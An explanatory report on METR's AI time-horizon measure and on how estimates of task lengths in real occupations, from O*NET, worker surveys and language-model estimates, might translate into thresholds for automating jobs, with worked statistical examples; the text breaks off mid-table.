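# Inferring how long a task AI must handle to automate a job, from the lengths of tasks in real work

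## What a time horizon is and how job data could turn it into an automation threshold

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task at which a statistical model predicts the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, published the measure in March 2025. Its chart, which has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, shows horizons rising from a couple of seconds for a 2019 model to many hours for the models of 2026.

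Time horizons are measured in hours, and so are the tasks people do at work, so anyone who knew how long the tasks in an occupation are could ask how long a horizon AI would need to do half of them, or nearly all of them. An automation threshold is a horizon that someone claims is enough for AI to do a stated share of a job or occupation. Whether job data can justify one depends on what METR's hours measure and on assumptions that connect performance on a benchmark to performance in a workplace.

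### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and neighbouring fields, which take from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A computer can score every task.

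METR then paid professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they could from roughly the same instructions as the AI agents. Their measured times are the baselines, and a task's length is the geometric mean of its successful baselines. Of 558 human attempts at the tasks longer than a minute or so, 286 succeeded. The lengths therefore leave out people who gave up but would have finished with much more time. For 21 tasks METR had no baselines, so the researchers estimated the time themselves.

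Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues turned every attempt into a plain success or failure, with human performance as the pass mark. For each agent they then fitted this curve:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula becomes p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). At β = 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task. The agent's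 success curve is its probability of success as a function of task length, and the horizon is one point on that curve.

The 80% horizon is another point on the same curve. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1. They did not estimate a 95% horizon because they had too few tasks to measure one with confidence.

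The average success rate across all the models fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the time tasks take humans, and that line accounted for about 80% of the variation. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in how hard they are for models, so they trust the trend across models more than any single model's horizon.

### What a horizon does not mean

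A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. In the FAQ to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new measurements, METR says that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it put at about 2 hours 17 minutes on its original task suite. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer whose two-hour tasks all resembled the ones GPT-5 always failed could not automate them with GPT-5, despite its horizon.

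METR also counts work as one task only if it is a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task. For METR, a long task is something like debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. This definition matters for jobs because a clerk who spends the whole year on ten-minute forms does only ten-minute tasks.

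### Where the measurements stand

METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks in January 2026 and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human baselines for only 5 of those 31, so the lengths of most of them are estimates. On this suite the 50% horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from 2024, compared with about every seven months over the full period since 2019.

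The models then became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on press coverage, lists the model at "at least 16 hours" and explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

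| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
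| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Metavert |

The first five rows are the January values. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, so they are approximate.

The 16-hour limit applies to the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, and METR has since added to them. On 20 November 2026 it published a new round of evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, the update includes far longer tasks than the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker on work that calls for judgement than on coding. In one test METR asked models to design new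 AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. If this difference between judgement and coding holds up, I think it is the important part of the update for reasoning about jobs, since most occupations mix work a computer could check with work it could not.

People also extrapolate horizons above 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who estimated that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based the estimate on Anthropic's internal index of model capability, and nobody timed people on a set of 40-hour tasks to produce it.

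### Jobs as bundles of tasks

To compare a horizon with a job, a forecaster needs a list of what people in that job do. The usual source is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks in each. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains in a review of attempts to predict automation that O*NET's most detailed entries are tasks, often specific to a single occupation, and that these are grouped under broader "work activities" that many occupations share. Each task entry is called a task statement.

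This use of O*NET draws on an idea from labour economics, that a job is a bundle of tasks. The economist David Autor defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", and his examples include moving an object and performing a calculation. Technology usually takes over some of a job's tasks and leaves others. For example, computers have changed most of what secretaries and software engineers do, but both jobs still exist.

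Estimates of how many jobs are at risk of automation can differ greatly depending on whether a study assesses whole occupations or individual tasks. In Epoch AI's account, Frey and Osborne (2013) asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations machines could take over, extrapolated to the rest, and classed about half of US employment as being at high risk. Arntz and colleagues (2016) assessed individual tasks, using a survey of workers, and got 9% across the OECD countries. The two figures cover different countries, but most of the later task-level studies also gave much lower estimates than Frey and Osborne.

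A task statement describes work but not how long it takes, so task lengths must come from another source. Task length means the working hours a person needs to complete one task without AI, excluding waiting. Elapsed time is the calendar time from start to finish, including waiting and time spent on other work. Suppose a lawyer spends three hours drafting a contract, sends it to the client, hears back eight days later and needs another hour to finish. The task length is four hours and the elapsed time is more than a week.

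METR measures time horizons in working hours. Kwa and colleagues' one-month horizon is 167 hours of work, while a calendar month has about 730 hours. A forecaster who took the lawyer's eight days as the length of the task would greatly overestimate the horizon AI needs.

### The inference, premise by premise

With METR's horizons on one side and task lengths on the other, the argument from job data to an automation threshold goes like this:

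1. Real jobs consist of tasks that have measurable lengths.
2. Researchers can estimate those lengths.
3. AI success falls with length in a known way.
4. An hour in the job equals an hour on the benchmark.
5. Doing the tasks amounts to doing the job.

An AI can automate the share of a job's tasks that are shorter than its time horizon. If 90% of an occupation's tasks take less than eight hours, an eight-hour horizon is the automation threshold for those tasks.

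Even someone who grants all five premises should be careful with that last step, because it treats the horizon as a wall, with success on everything below it and failure on everything above. The success curve slopes. Take an invented job with four equally common tasks, of 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and sixteen hours, and an agent with a four-hour horizon and β = 1. Three of the four tasks are no longer than the horizon, which suggests 75%. The curve gives success rates of 94%, 80%, 50% and 20%, and their average is 61%. That average is the agent's coverage: the share of tasks, instances or hours that it would complete. (Weighting the four tasks by hours would give a different number again.)

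The second premise is mostly a problem of data. Critics dispute the other four, and METR shares some of their doubts. METR writes in its FAQ that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It gives three reasons: its baselines come from people new to the project, horizons vary greatly between fields, and most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score.

Premise 1 assumes that work divides into separate tasks with clear boundaries. Lee objects that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that what needs doing is sometimes unclear, and that the goal may change along the way.

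On premise 3, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty does rise that way over most of the range, but it hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold gain in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The kind of work matters too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded 46% of the time on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of the time on those of four to eight. But they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users, and a forecaster who knew only a task's length could not tell which of those rates to expect.

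Premise 4 is currently the most disputed. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on tasks of about four hours. Naam grants that a gap of perhaps up to tenfold was to be expected, since an expert in a particular field is often much faster than the generally skilled people METR timed.

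Premise 5 would be open to doubt even if AI could do every task on the list. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses that none of METR's tasks involves coordinating or competing with anyone else, a limitation METR's researchers acknowledge. Epoch AI's review describes how, once machines do some of the tasks in a job, people rearrange the work around them, and the remaining tasks change and become more important. A length distribution taken from the job before AI may not describe the work that is left.

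## Counting task statements, task instances and working hours

The share of an occupation's tasks that take less than eight hours could be a share of the task statements in a database, of the occasions on which somebody does a task, or of the hours people spend working. These shares can differ enormously for the same workers, and the time horizon AI would need to automate the job changes with them. A forecaster who reads that 80% of tasks take less than eight hours can't conclude from that figure alone that AI with an eight-hour horizon could do 80% of the work.

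The statement distribution weights every task statement in an occupation equally. The instance distribution weights every task instance equally, so a task a clerk does a thousand times a year counts a thousand times. The hours distribution weights every working hour equally, so a forty-hour instance counts forty times as much as a one-hour instance.

Here is an invented job at an insurance company, with five task statements:

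| Task statement | Instances a year | Hours per instance | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a customer's question | 1,000 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Process a claim | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Write the monthly report | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Train a new colleague | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Audit a branch's accounts | 6 | 160 | 960 |

Four of the five statements, or 80%, describe tasks shorter than eight hours. So do 99.6% of the instances. But those instances take up only 44% of the hours, because six audits fill more than half the year. (The statement figure also depends on how the database's editors divide up the work. If they split claims into two lines, it rises to 83% without anyone's work changing.)

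The table simplifies by giving each task statement a single length. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the task "Write fiction or nonfiction prose", one instance of which is writing the third chapter of a particular novel. Another instance might be writing a two-page story, so the statement covers a range of lengths. Ordering statements by length requires first choosing a typical instance of each.

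One formula links the distributions. If workers perform task k on average f_k times a year, and an instance takes m_k hours on average, then:

time share of task k = f_k · m_k / (sum of f · m over all the tasks in the job)

The audits take up 960 of the 1,700 hours, or 56%, although they are only 0.4% of the instances. O*NET's surveys ask workers how often they do a task but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, therefore assume that all the tasks in an occupation take equally long. The lengths then cancel out of the formula, leaving the share of instances. They acknowledge that this may give too little weight to rare, long pieces of work, and the audits are an extreme case.

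The length in the formula must be the mean rather than a typical length such as the median. When a few instances are very long, the mean can be several times the median, so multiplying the frequency by the median can leave out most of the hours.

### Why the hours are in the longer tasks

Arratia and Goldstein (2010), in *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility*, explain the effect with a cafeteria. Suppose 100 students are asked how many people sat at their table, and 20 say they ate alone, 30 in pairs, 30 in threes and 20 in fours. The 20 who ate alone used 20 tables, while the 20 who ate in fours used only five. The students used 50 tables in all, so 40% of tables had one person, although only 20% of students ate alone. A table of four has four chances to appear in a survey of students but only one in a survey of tables.

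Counting working hours instead of task instances gives longer tasks more weight. A randomly chosen moment from someone's working year is forty times as likely to fall in a given forty-hour task as in a given one-hour task. Statisticians call this size bias. If f(t) is the density of instances of length t, the density of hours is t · f(t) divided by the mean length. Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013) prove in *Size bias for one and all* that this weighting never shifts a distribution toward smaller values, so in any occupation, tasks below any given cut-off cannot make up a larger share of hours than of instances.

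The way researchers collect task lengths determines which distribution they get. Drawing closed tickets at random from a software team's records samples task instances. If researchers instead call workers at random moments and ask about their current task, they are sampling working hours. Longer tasks are then already more likely to be picked, so weighting the answers by length would count length twice.

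### A worked example

Take another invented occupation, in which the median task instance lasts two hours and 80% of instances last less than eight. Suppose the lengths are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the usual bell curve. The 80th percentile of a bell curve lies 0.84 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithms is

s = ln(8 / 2) / 0.84 ≈ 1.65

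(Statisticians usually write this as sigma, but σ already stands for the logistic function in METR's formula.)

To get from instances to hours, write x for the logarithm of length and μ for its mean, here ln 2. The density of instances at x is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)² / 2s²). Each instance contributes hours in proportion to its length, which is e^x, so multiply by e^x and complete the square:

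e^x · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2s²) = constant · exp(−(x − μ − s²)² / 2s²)

On the log scale, working hours follow a bell curve of the same width as the one for task instances, shifted right by s². In hours, this multiplies every quantile by exp(s²), about 15 here. Half of all working hours go to tasks longer than 30 hours, although half of all instances take less than two hours. The 80th percentile rises from 8 hours when counting instances to about 120 when counting working hours.

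The same shift gives the share of working hours spent on tasks shorter than eight hours. Eight hours is 0.84 standard deviations above the middle of the instance distribution. The middle of the hours distribution is 1.65 standard deviations higher, so eight hours is 0.81 standard deviations below it, and only 21% of a bell curve lies below that point. The claim that 80% of tasks are shorter than eight hours is therefore true of this occupation's task instances, but it overstates the share of working hours by a factor of nearly four.

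The spread of the lengths matters as much as the 80th percentile. If the median were still two hours but 80% of instances took less than four, s would be 0.82 and converting from instances to hours would only double the quantiles. A forecaster who knows only one percentile cannot make this conversion.

The conversion also depends on long tasks that researchers seldom observe. In the eight-hour example, about one instance in 280 takes longer than a working month (167 hours), and those instances contain 15% of the hours. A sample of 100 tasks would probably include none of them. These figures assume a lognormal distribution, and a real occupation may have a thinner or fatter tail.

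### Coverage

Coverage, the average success rate over a set of tasks, becomes a weighted average once the forecaster has chosen a distribution:

coverage = w₁ · p(t₁) + w₂ · p(t₂) + … + wₙ · p(tₙ)

Here p(t) is the success curve, and the weights w add up to one. They are equal when counting statements or instances, and proportional to task length when counting hours. For a continuous distribution with density g, coverage is the integral of p(t) · g(t).

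The forecaster at the start of this section used a hard cut-off, which sets p to 1 for instances shorter than the horizon and 0 for longer ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, the 80th percentile of the invented occupation's instances, this gives 80% coverage. Under METR's sloping curve with β = 1, the same agent completes about 82% of the instances shorter than eight hours and about 31% of the longer ones, so coverage is about 72% (0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 31%).

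| | By instances | By hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share in tasks shorter than 8 hours | 80% | 21% |
| Coverage with an 8-hour horizon and β = 1 | 72% | 29% |
| Horizon needed for 80%, hard cut-off | 8 hours | about 120 hours |
| Horizon needed for 80% coverage, β = 1 | about 15 hours | about 220 hours |

With an eight-hour horizon, replacing the hard cut-off with the sloped curve lowers coverage of instances but raises coverage of hours from 21% to 29%. Most of the hours are in tasks longer than the horizon, where the cut-off assumes no success and the curve assumes some. That extra success is the least certain part of the calculation. About 65% of this occupation's hours are in tasks longer than 16 hours, and METR said in May 2026 that its measurements were unreliable above that length. The hours column therefore relies on a curve fitted mostly to shorter tasks.

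Requiring higher reliability helps less than one might expect. With β = 1, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 32 hours. It would cover about 88% of task instances but only about half of working hours.

The AI company Anthropic (2026) uses records of how people use its Claude models to estimate "effective AI coverage", the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully. It weights the success rate on each O*NET task by how long the task takes and how often workers do it. The weights make a large difference. Data entry workers have among the highest effective coverage of any occupation, even though only two of their nine tasks appear in the usage records, because reading and entering data from documents fills most of their day. The weights lower the coverage of microbiologists, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not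 the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of their time.

Anthropic uses a separate success rate for each task, so it does not have to assume that length predicts failure. Its rates have other weaknesses, because Claude judges its own success and people tend to bring it tasks they already expect it to succeed at.

### Weighting by wages or by value

Hourly pay varies, so a forecaster might weight tasks by what employers pay for them. Bouquet and Sheffi compare shares of labour and wages in the US workforce, sorting tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. Tasks that software built on a language model could speed up that much account for 42% of labour but 51% of wages, while tasks with no such potential account for 43% of labour and 34% of wages. Tasks that a plain chatbot could speed up that much account for about 15% of each.

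These nine-point differences are much smaller than the gap between 80% and 21% in the invented occupation. They arise entirely between occupations, because Bouquet and Sheffi divide each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to each task's share of the work. Weighting by wages therefore changes nothing within an occupation, but it would matter within a team whose members earn very different amounts, such as a law firm where partners negotiate and juniors search documents.

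The value of a task is harder to measure than its wage because it depends on the other tasks. A teacher who plans lessons twice as fast still has to teach the class. Economists express this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another and can't be determined from task lengths. Anthropic estimates that current use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade if the elasticity is 1, the case in which time savings add up with each task weighted by its time. At 0.5, where slow tasks hold back the rest, the gain is 0.7 to 0.9 points. At 1.5, where workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up, it is 2.2 to 2.6 points.

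### Which distribution answers which question

Counting task statements measures how many parts of a job AI can affect. This helps a manager decide where to try a tool or a trainer decide what to teach, but it is a poor guide to how much work would change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare the count with the share of working time, which they estimated partly with a language model. Language models could speed up 44% of massage therapists' tasks, with non-central tasks given half weight, but those tasks take only 16% of working time. For actuaries, the figures are 37% and 89%.

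Counting task instances is useful for managing a queue. For example, a support desk that wants to know how many tickets would never reach a person needs the share of instances that AI can handle, even if the remaining tickets take most of the staff's day.

An estimate of hours saved should start from the hours distribution and subtract the time people spend instructing the agent and checking its work. If an agent succeeds with probability p on a task of t hours, and a person spends c hours instructing and checking, the expected saving is roughly p · t − c. An agent with an eight-hour horizon and β = 1 succeeds at 97% of fifteen-minute tasks. If instructing and checking take ten minutes, it saves less than five minutes per task on average. Coverage by hours is therefore an upper limit on the time saved, and for short tasks it can be far too high.

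None of the distributions shows how many jobs AI would remove. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the hours of five people who do the same work. One person could do the rest if the remaining work can be combined and customers don't ask for more because the service is cheaper. But if the remaining hours are visits to five different towns on the same morning, the employer still needs five people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that wages and employment need not fall in an occupation with a large share of exposed time. The economists Gans and Goldfarb, whose work Anthropic cites, argue that pay can even rise as the tasks AI cannot do become more valuable, at least until AI can do the whole job.

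## Task lengths estimated from occupational databases

O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so anyone who wants task lengths for a whole economy has to estimate them. In 2025 a hackathon team asked a language model for estimates. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked workers how long specific examples of tasks took. Others started from how often workers do each task and tried to work out how a working day divides among a job's tasks.

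### Asking a language model

The hackathon, held with the AI safety organisation Apart Research, was about the economics of transformative AI. The team wanted to know how much AI systems' tendency to lose track during long pieces of work was holding back automation. They used "sequential coherence" to mean the ability to keep up the same quality of performance over a long series of steps. One illustration was a puzzle by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, in which people put marbles into jars and take them out, and the model has to keep track. Each step is trivial, but OpenAI's GPT-4o could manage only 50 to 70 steps, and its successor o1 struggled with 250.

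No database records how many steps a task has, so the team used the time a person would need as a proxy, reasoning that longer tasks usually have more steps. They acknowledged that this proxy is misleading when a task takes a long time because each step is slow.

The team took the O*NET task statements that an existing classification marks as possible to do remotely. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash give a low and a high estimate of how long a person would need for each task, excluding waiting time. To keep the estimates realistic, they estimated about 100 task lengths by hand, using data where they could, and changed the model and the prompt until the output matched these well enough. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they adjusted the method to get it. They hoped to replace the hand estimates with experimental data later.

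About 80% of the tasks were estimated to take eight hours or less. Few were estimated to take more than a week, and a handful more than six months. In the five occupation groups with the most remote work, the 80% figure held for every group except architecture and engineering.

The ranges behind the 80% are wide. Three quarters of the tasks take a day or less by Gemini's low estimates, and six days or less by its high estimates. The team said that half of all tasks take "between two to twenty hours", which probably means that the median task has a low estimate of two hours and a high estimate of twenty. If so, the 80% comes from the low end of the ranges. A lognormal curve fitted to the high estimates, counting a day as eight hours, puts only about a quarter of the tasks at eight hours or less.

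For nine tasks in ten, the high estimate is at most ten times the low one. A factor of ten is only about 3.3 doublings of the time horizon, so it shifts a forecast by just under two years at the seven-month doubling time the team assumed, or by about ten months at the faster pace METR has measured since 2024.

The longest estimates also seem to be in calendar time rather than working hours. For the statement "Conduct research in a particular field of knowledge and publish findings", Gemini's range ran from 40 hours to one year, which the team described as a 216-fold difference. That ratio implies a year of 8,640 hours, or 360 days of 24 hours, whereas a year of work is about 2,000 hours, only 50 times the low estimate. This hardly affects the share of tasks under eight hours, but it makes the longest tasks look more than four times as long as they are, which would push back the projected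 date at which AI could do them by about 15 months on the team's trend.

### The forecast for 2026

The team extrapolated the seven-month doubling that Kwa and colleagues had measured, and expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon in 2026. They wrote that by 2028 less than 20% of tasks would still be too long for AI, and that by 2030 AI would have enough coherence "to essentially take over the US economy" if there were no other obstacles. On that trend, the horizon in 2030 would be between two and six working months, and Gemini had estimated that almost no tasks take longer than six months.

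The team gave two conflicting figures for the share of tasks AI would be coherent enough to do in 2026, "nearly 20%" in one passage and "more than 60%" in another. The first may be based on the high estimates of task length and the second on the low ones. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would be a little over five hours in the middle of 2026. Lognormal curves drawn through Gemini's figures put about 16% of tasks below that length by the high estimates and about 68% by the low ones.

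The team also calculated that automating 80% of the tasks in the five most remote occupation groups would be worth $3.72 trillion. This calculation assumes that 80% of the task statements account for 80% of the work.

Horizons grew faster than the team assumed. Their trend implied an eight-hour horizon in about November 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed eight hours by early that year, and the early Claude Mythos Preview that METR added in May almost certainly had.

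The team had claimed only that one bottleneck would disappear. They said that memory, context, learning by doing and cooperation might matter just as much, and that METR's coding tasks lack the messiness of real workplaces. The forecast is therefore consistent with people still doing most remote work in late 2026. AI reached the eight-hour horizon early, but this doesn't confirm the estimated task lengths, because METR measured the horizon on its own tasks. AI would have reached it at the same time even if Gemini's estimates had been ten times too low.

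The outcome suggests that task length was not the main limit on AI. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents still failed most of the company's research tasks of four to eight hours. Either something besides length limited them, or an hour of OpenAI's research is harder than an hour of METR's benchmark.

### Statements too vague to time

The team attributed Gemini's widest ranges to ambiguous task statements. The research example supports this explanation, because "Conduct research and publish findings" could mean a short note or a book.

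Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) makes the same complaint about the O*NET task statements closest to AI research. The first of the 15 tasks O*NET lists for "Computer and Information Research Scientists" is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Nearly everything a software engineer does could count as that, and O*NET doesn't describe the work in any more detail. Ten minutes and three years would both be reasonable estimates of how long it takes.

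Epoch AI drafted its own list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, such as monitoring a training run for problems. Its researchers split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate some parts much earlier than others. This is sensible for tracking automation, but splitting tasks makes them shorter, so a larger share would fall below eight hours.

### Asking workers about specific assignments

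To get time estimates from vague statements, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) turned thousands of them into specific assignments and asked people in each occupation how long the assignments would take. Their paper, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, is mainly about how well language models do the assignments, but they also collected the largest set of task lengths that comes from workers.

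The researchers started from 18,786 task statements and had GPT-4 pick those for which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768. GPT-5 then wrote six assignments of about 150 words or less for each statement. It also checked that each assignment was a meaningful part of the task, required only text as output, and included all the necessary information. The researchers dropped 232 statements for which GPT-5 could not produce enough valid assignments.

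Next they used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. The workers judged whether an assignment was realistic and representative, and the researchers replaced it if not. The workers also reported how long the assignment would take and graded five language models' answers to it. Mertens and colleagues discarded and recollected about 43% of the data, for reasons that included failed attention checks and implausible times. The results so far cover 12,078 assignments from 6,648 statements.

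Most of the assignments take between one and ten hours. The median is 2.75 hours and the mean is 10.6. The shortest tenth take half an hour or less, and the longest tenth take 25 hours or more. The mean is far above the median, which implies a long tail. A lognormal distribution with the same ratio of mean to median would have almost exactly the same spread as the invented occupation in the previous section. It would put about three quarters of the assignments below eight hours, close to the hackathon team's 80%.

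The average hides large differences between kinds of work:

| Job family | Mean length in hours |
|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 |
| Management | 16.8 |
| Business and financial operations | 13.7 |
| Legal | 10.1 |
| Education and library | 7.5 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 3.8 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 |
| Healthcare support | 1.3 |

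Architecture and engineering, the hackathon team's exception, has the longest tasks here too. The automation threshold for office support could be several times lower than the one for engineers, and a single threshold for the whole economy would hide that difference.

There are two reasons for caution about the agreement between the two studies. Mertens and colleagues collected one or two assignments per statement regardless of how often workers do the task, so their distribution is closest to one that weights every statement equally. The filter also removed work that depends on opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people, which probably excluded many of the longest tasks.

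GPT-5's wording also influenced the lengths. It turned the statement about helping students outside class into a request to outline what a tutor would do in a 30-minute video call. The reported length was 30 minutes, which is the length of the call, but writing the outline could take much more or less time. GPT-5 turned another statement, about developing the executive potential of junior employees, into an assignment to design a nine-month leadership programme. The reported length was one week, which might well be right for designing the programme, but the statement could just as easily cover running it for nine months.

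The longest answers, like Gemini's, could refer to either working hours or calendar time. The researchers' chart of task lengths shows one day as longer than eight hours, so a day there presumably means 24 hours. If a worker who answered "a week" meant five working days, or 40 hours, counting the answer as 168 hours makes the task look about four times as long as it is.

### Working out lengths from the working day

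Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first asked a language model for the length of each task. When they multiplied the answers by O*NET's frequencies, the total came to more hours than people work. The hackathon team didn't check its estimates against working hours, so they may also be too long. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then built the length of the working day into their method, and used the language model only to pick the longer of two tasks.

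The researchers first estimated how often workers do each task. O*NET's respondents choose one of seven categories, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". The researchers counted "hourly or more" as seven times a day, "several times daily" as twice and "daily" as once. They converted the rarer categories to fractions of an instance per day using data on working hours from the Current Population Survey, a US government survey of households. They then averaged over respondents, including those who never do the task, to get the expected number of instances per day. By this estimate, dental hygienists clean deposits from teeth about six times a day and run community health clinics about once in a thousand days.

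GPT-5.2 then compared every pair of tasks in an occupation. The researchers dropped pairs for which it answered "same" or "can't tell", or gave its answer a probability below 70%. They used the remaining answers to rank the tasks from shortest to longest with Copeland's method, a voting rule that ranks options by how many head-to-head comparisons they win.

The last step finds lengths that fit both the ranking and the frequencies. If a worker does task k on average f_k times a day and an instance takes w_k hours, then

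w₁ · f₁ + w₂ · f₂ + … + wₙ · fₙ = 7

The seven hours are a standard eight-hour day minus an allowance for breaks and for work that O*NET doesn't list. Each task must also be longer than the one ranked below it by at least a fixed margin, and no length can be negative. Many sets of lengths can meet these conditions, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose the set with the largest gap between the longest and the shortest task.

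An invented job with three tasks shows how much depends on the margin. The worker answers emails seven times a day, attends two meetings a day and writes one report every five days. GPT-5.2 might rank the report as longest and the emails as shortest. The lengths could then work out in very different ways:

| Hours per day spent on | Emails | Meetings | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour margin, largest gap between lengths | 0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
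| Half-hour margin, lengths as equal as possible | 4.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Margin of 2.9 hours, largest gap between lengths | 0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |

With a half-hour margin, the report takes 30 hours in the first row and 1.6 hours in the second. The ranking and the frequencies are the same in both, so the difference comes from the choice of goal. With a margin of 2.9 hours, the conditions leave the estimates almost no room to vary, so the margin determines them.

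Real occupations have many more tasks, and the researchers' results look more like the last row. For 64% of occupations, no set of lengths could satisfy the whole ranking with the margin they used, so they removed ranking conditions, starting with the shortest task, until one could. The remaining solutions were fairly similar. The most different one they found for each occupation was on average 1.5 hours of a seven-hour day away from the one they reported. Their conclusions about AI hardly changed when they replaced their goal with one that favours equal time shares. This is good evidence that the choice of goal matters little, but weaker evidence for the lengths, because a wide margin will make the solutions similar whether or not the margin is right.

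To check the ranking, the researchers recruited lawyers, secretaries, software developers, human resources managers and customer service representatives, and kept 10 or 11 workers from each occupation after screening. The workers compared pairs of tasks from their own jobs. Their combined ranking agreed with the one from the linear programme with a Kendall's tau of 0.50 to 0.66. A tau of 0.5 means the rankings put about three quarters of the pairs in the same order. Individual workers agreed with their colleagues' combined ranking to about the same degree. For customer service representatives, the agreement narrowly missed statistical significance.

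The workers confirmed the order of the tasks but not their lengths in hours. An automation threshold depends on those lengths, and the method is least reliable for rare tasks. A task done once a year lasts about 18 hours if it takes 1% of a worker's time and about 55 hours if it takes 3%. Mistaking 1% for 3% would barely change an estimate of how much of the job AI can affect, but it would triple the estimated horizon AI needs for the task.

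Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were after time shares rather than thresholds, and the shares change which jobs look most exposed to AI. They compared two lists of the 25 most exposed occupations. One list uses the share of tasks that language models could speed up, with half weight for non-central tasks, and the other uses the share of working time. Eleven occupations differ:

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed | Change |
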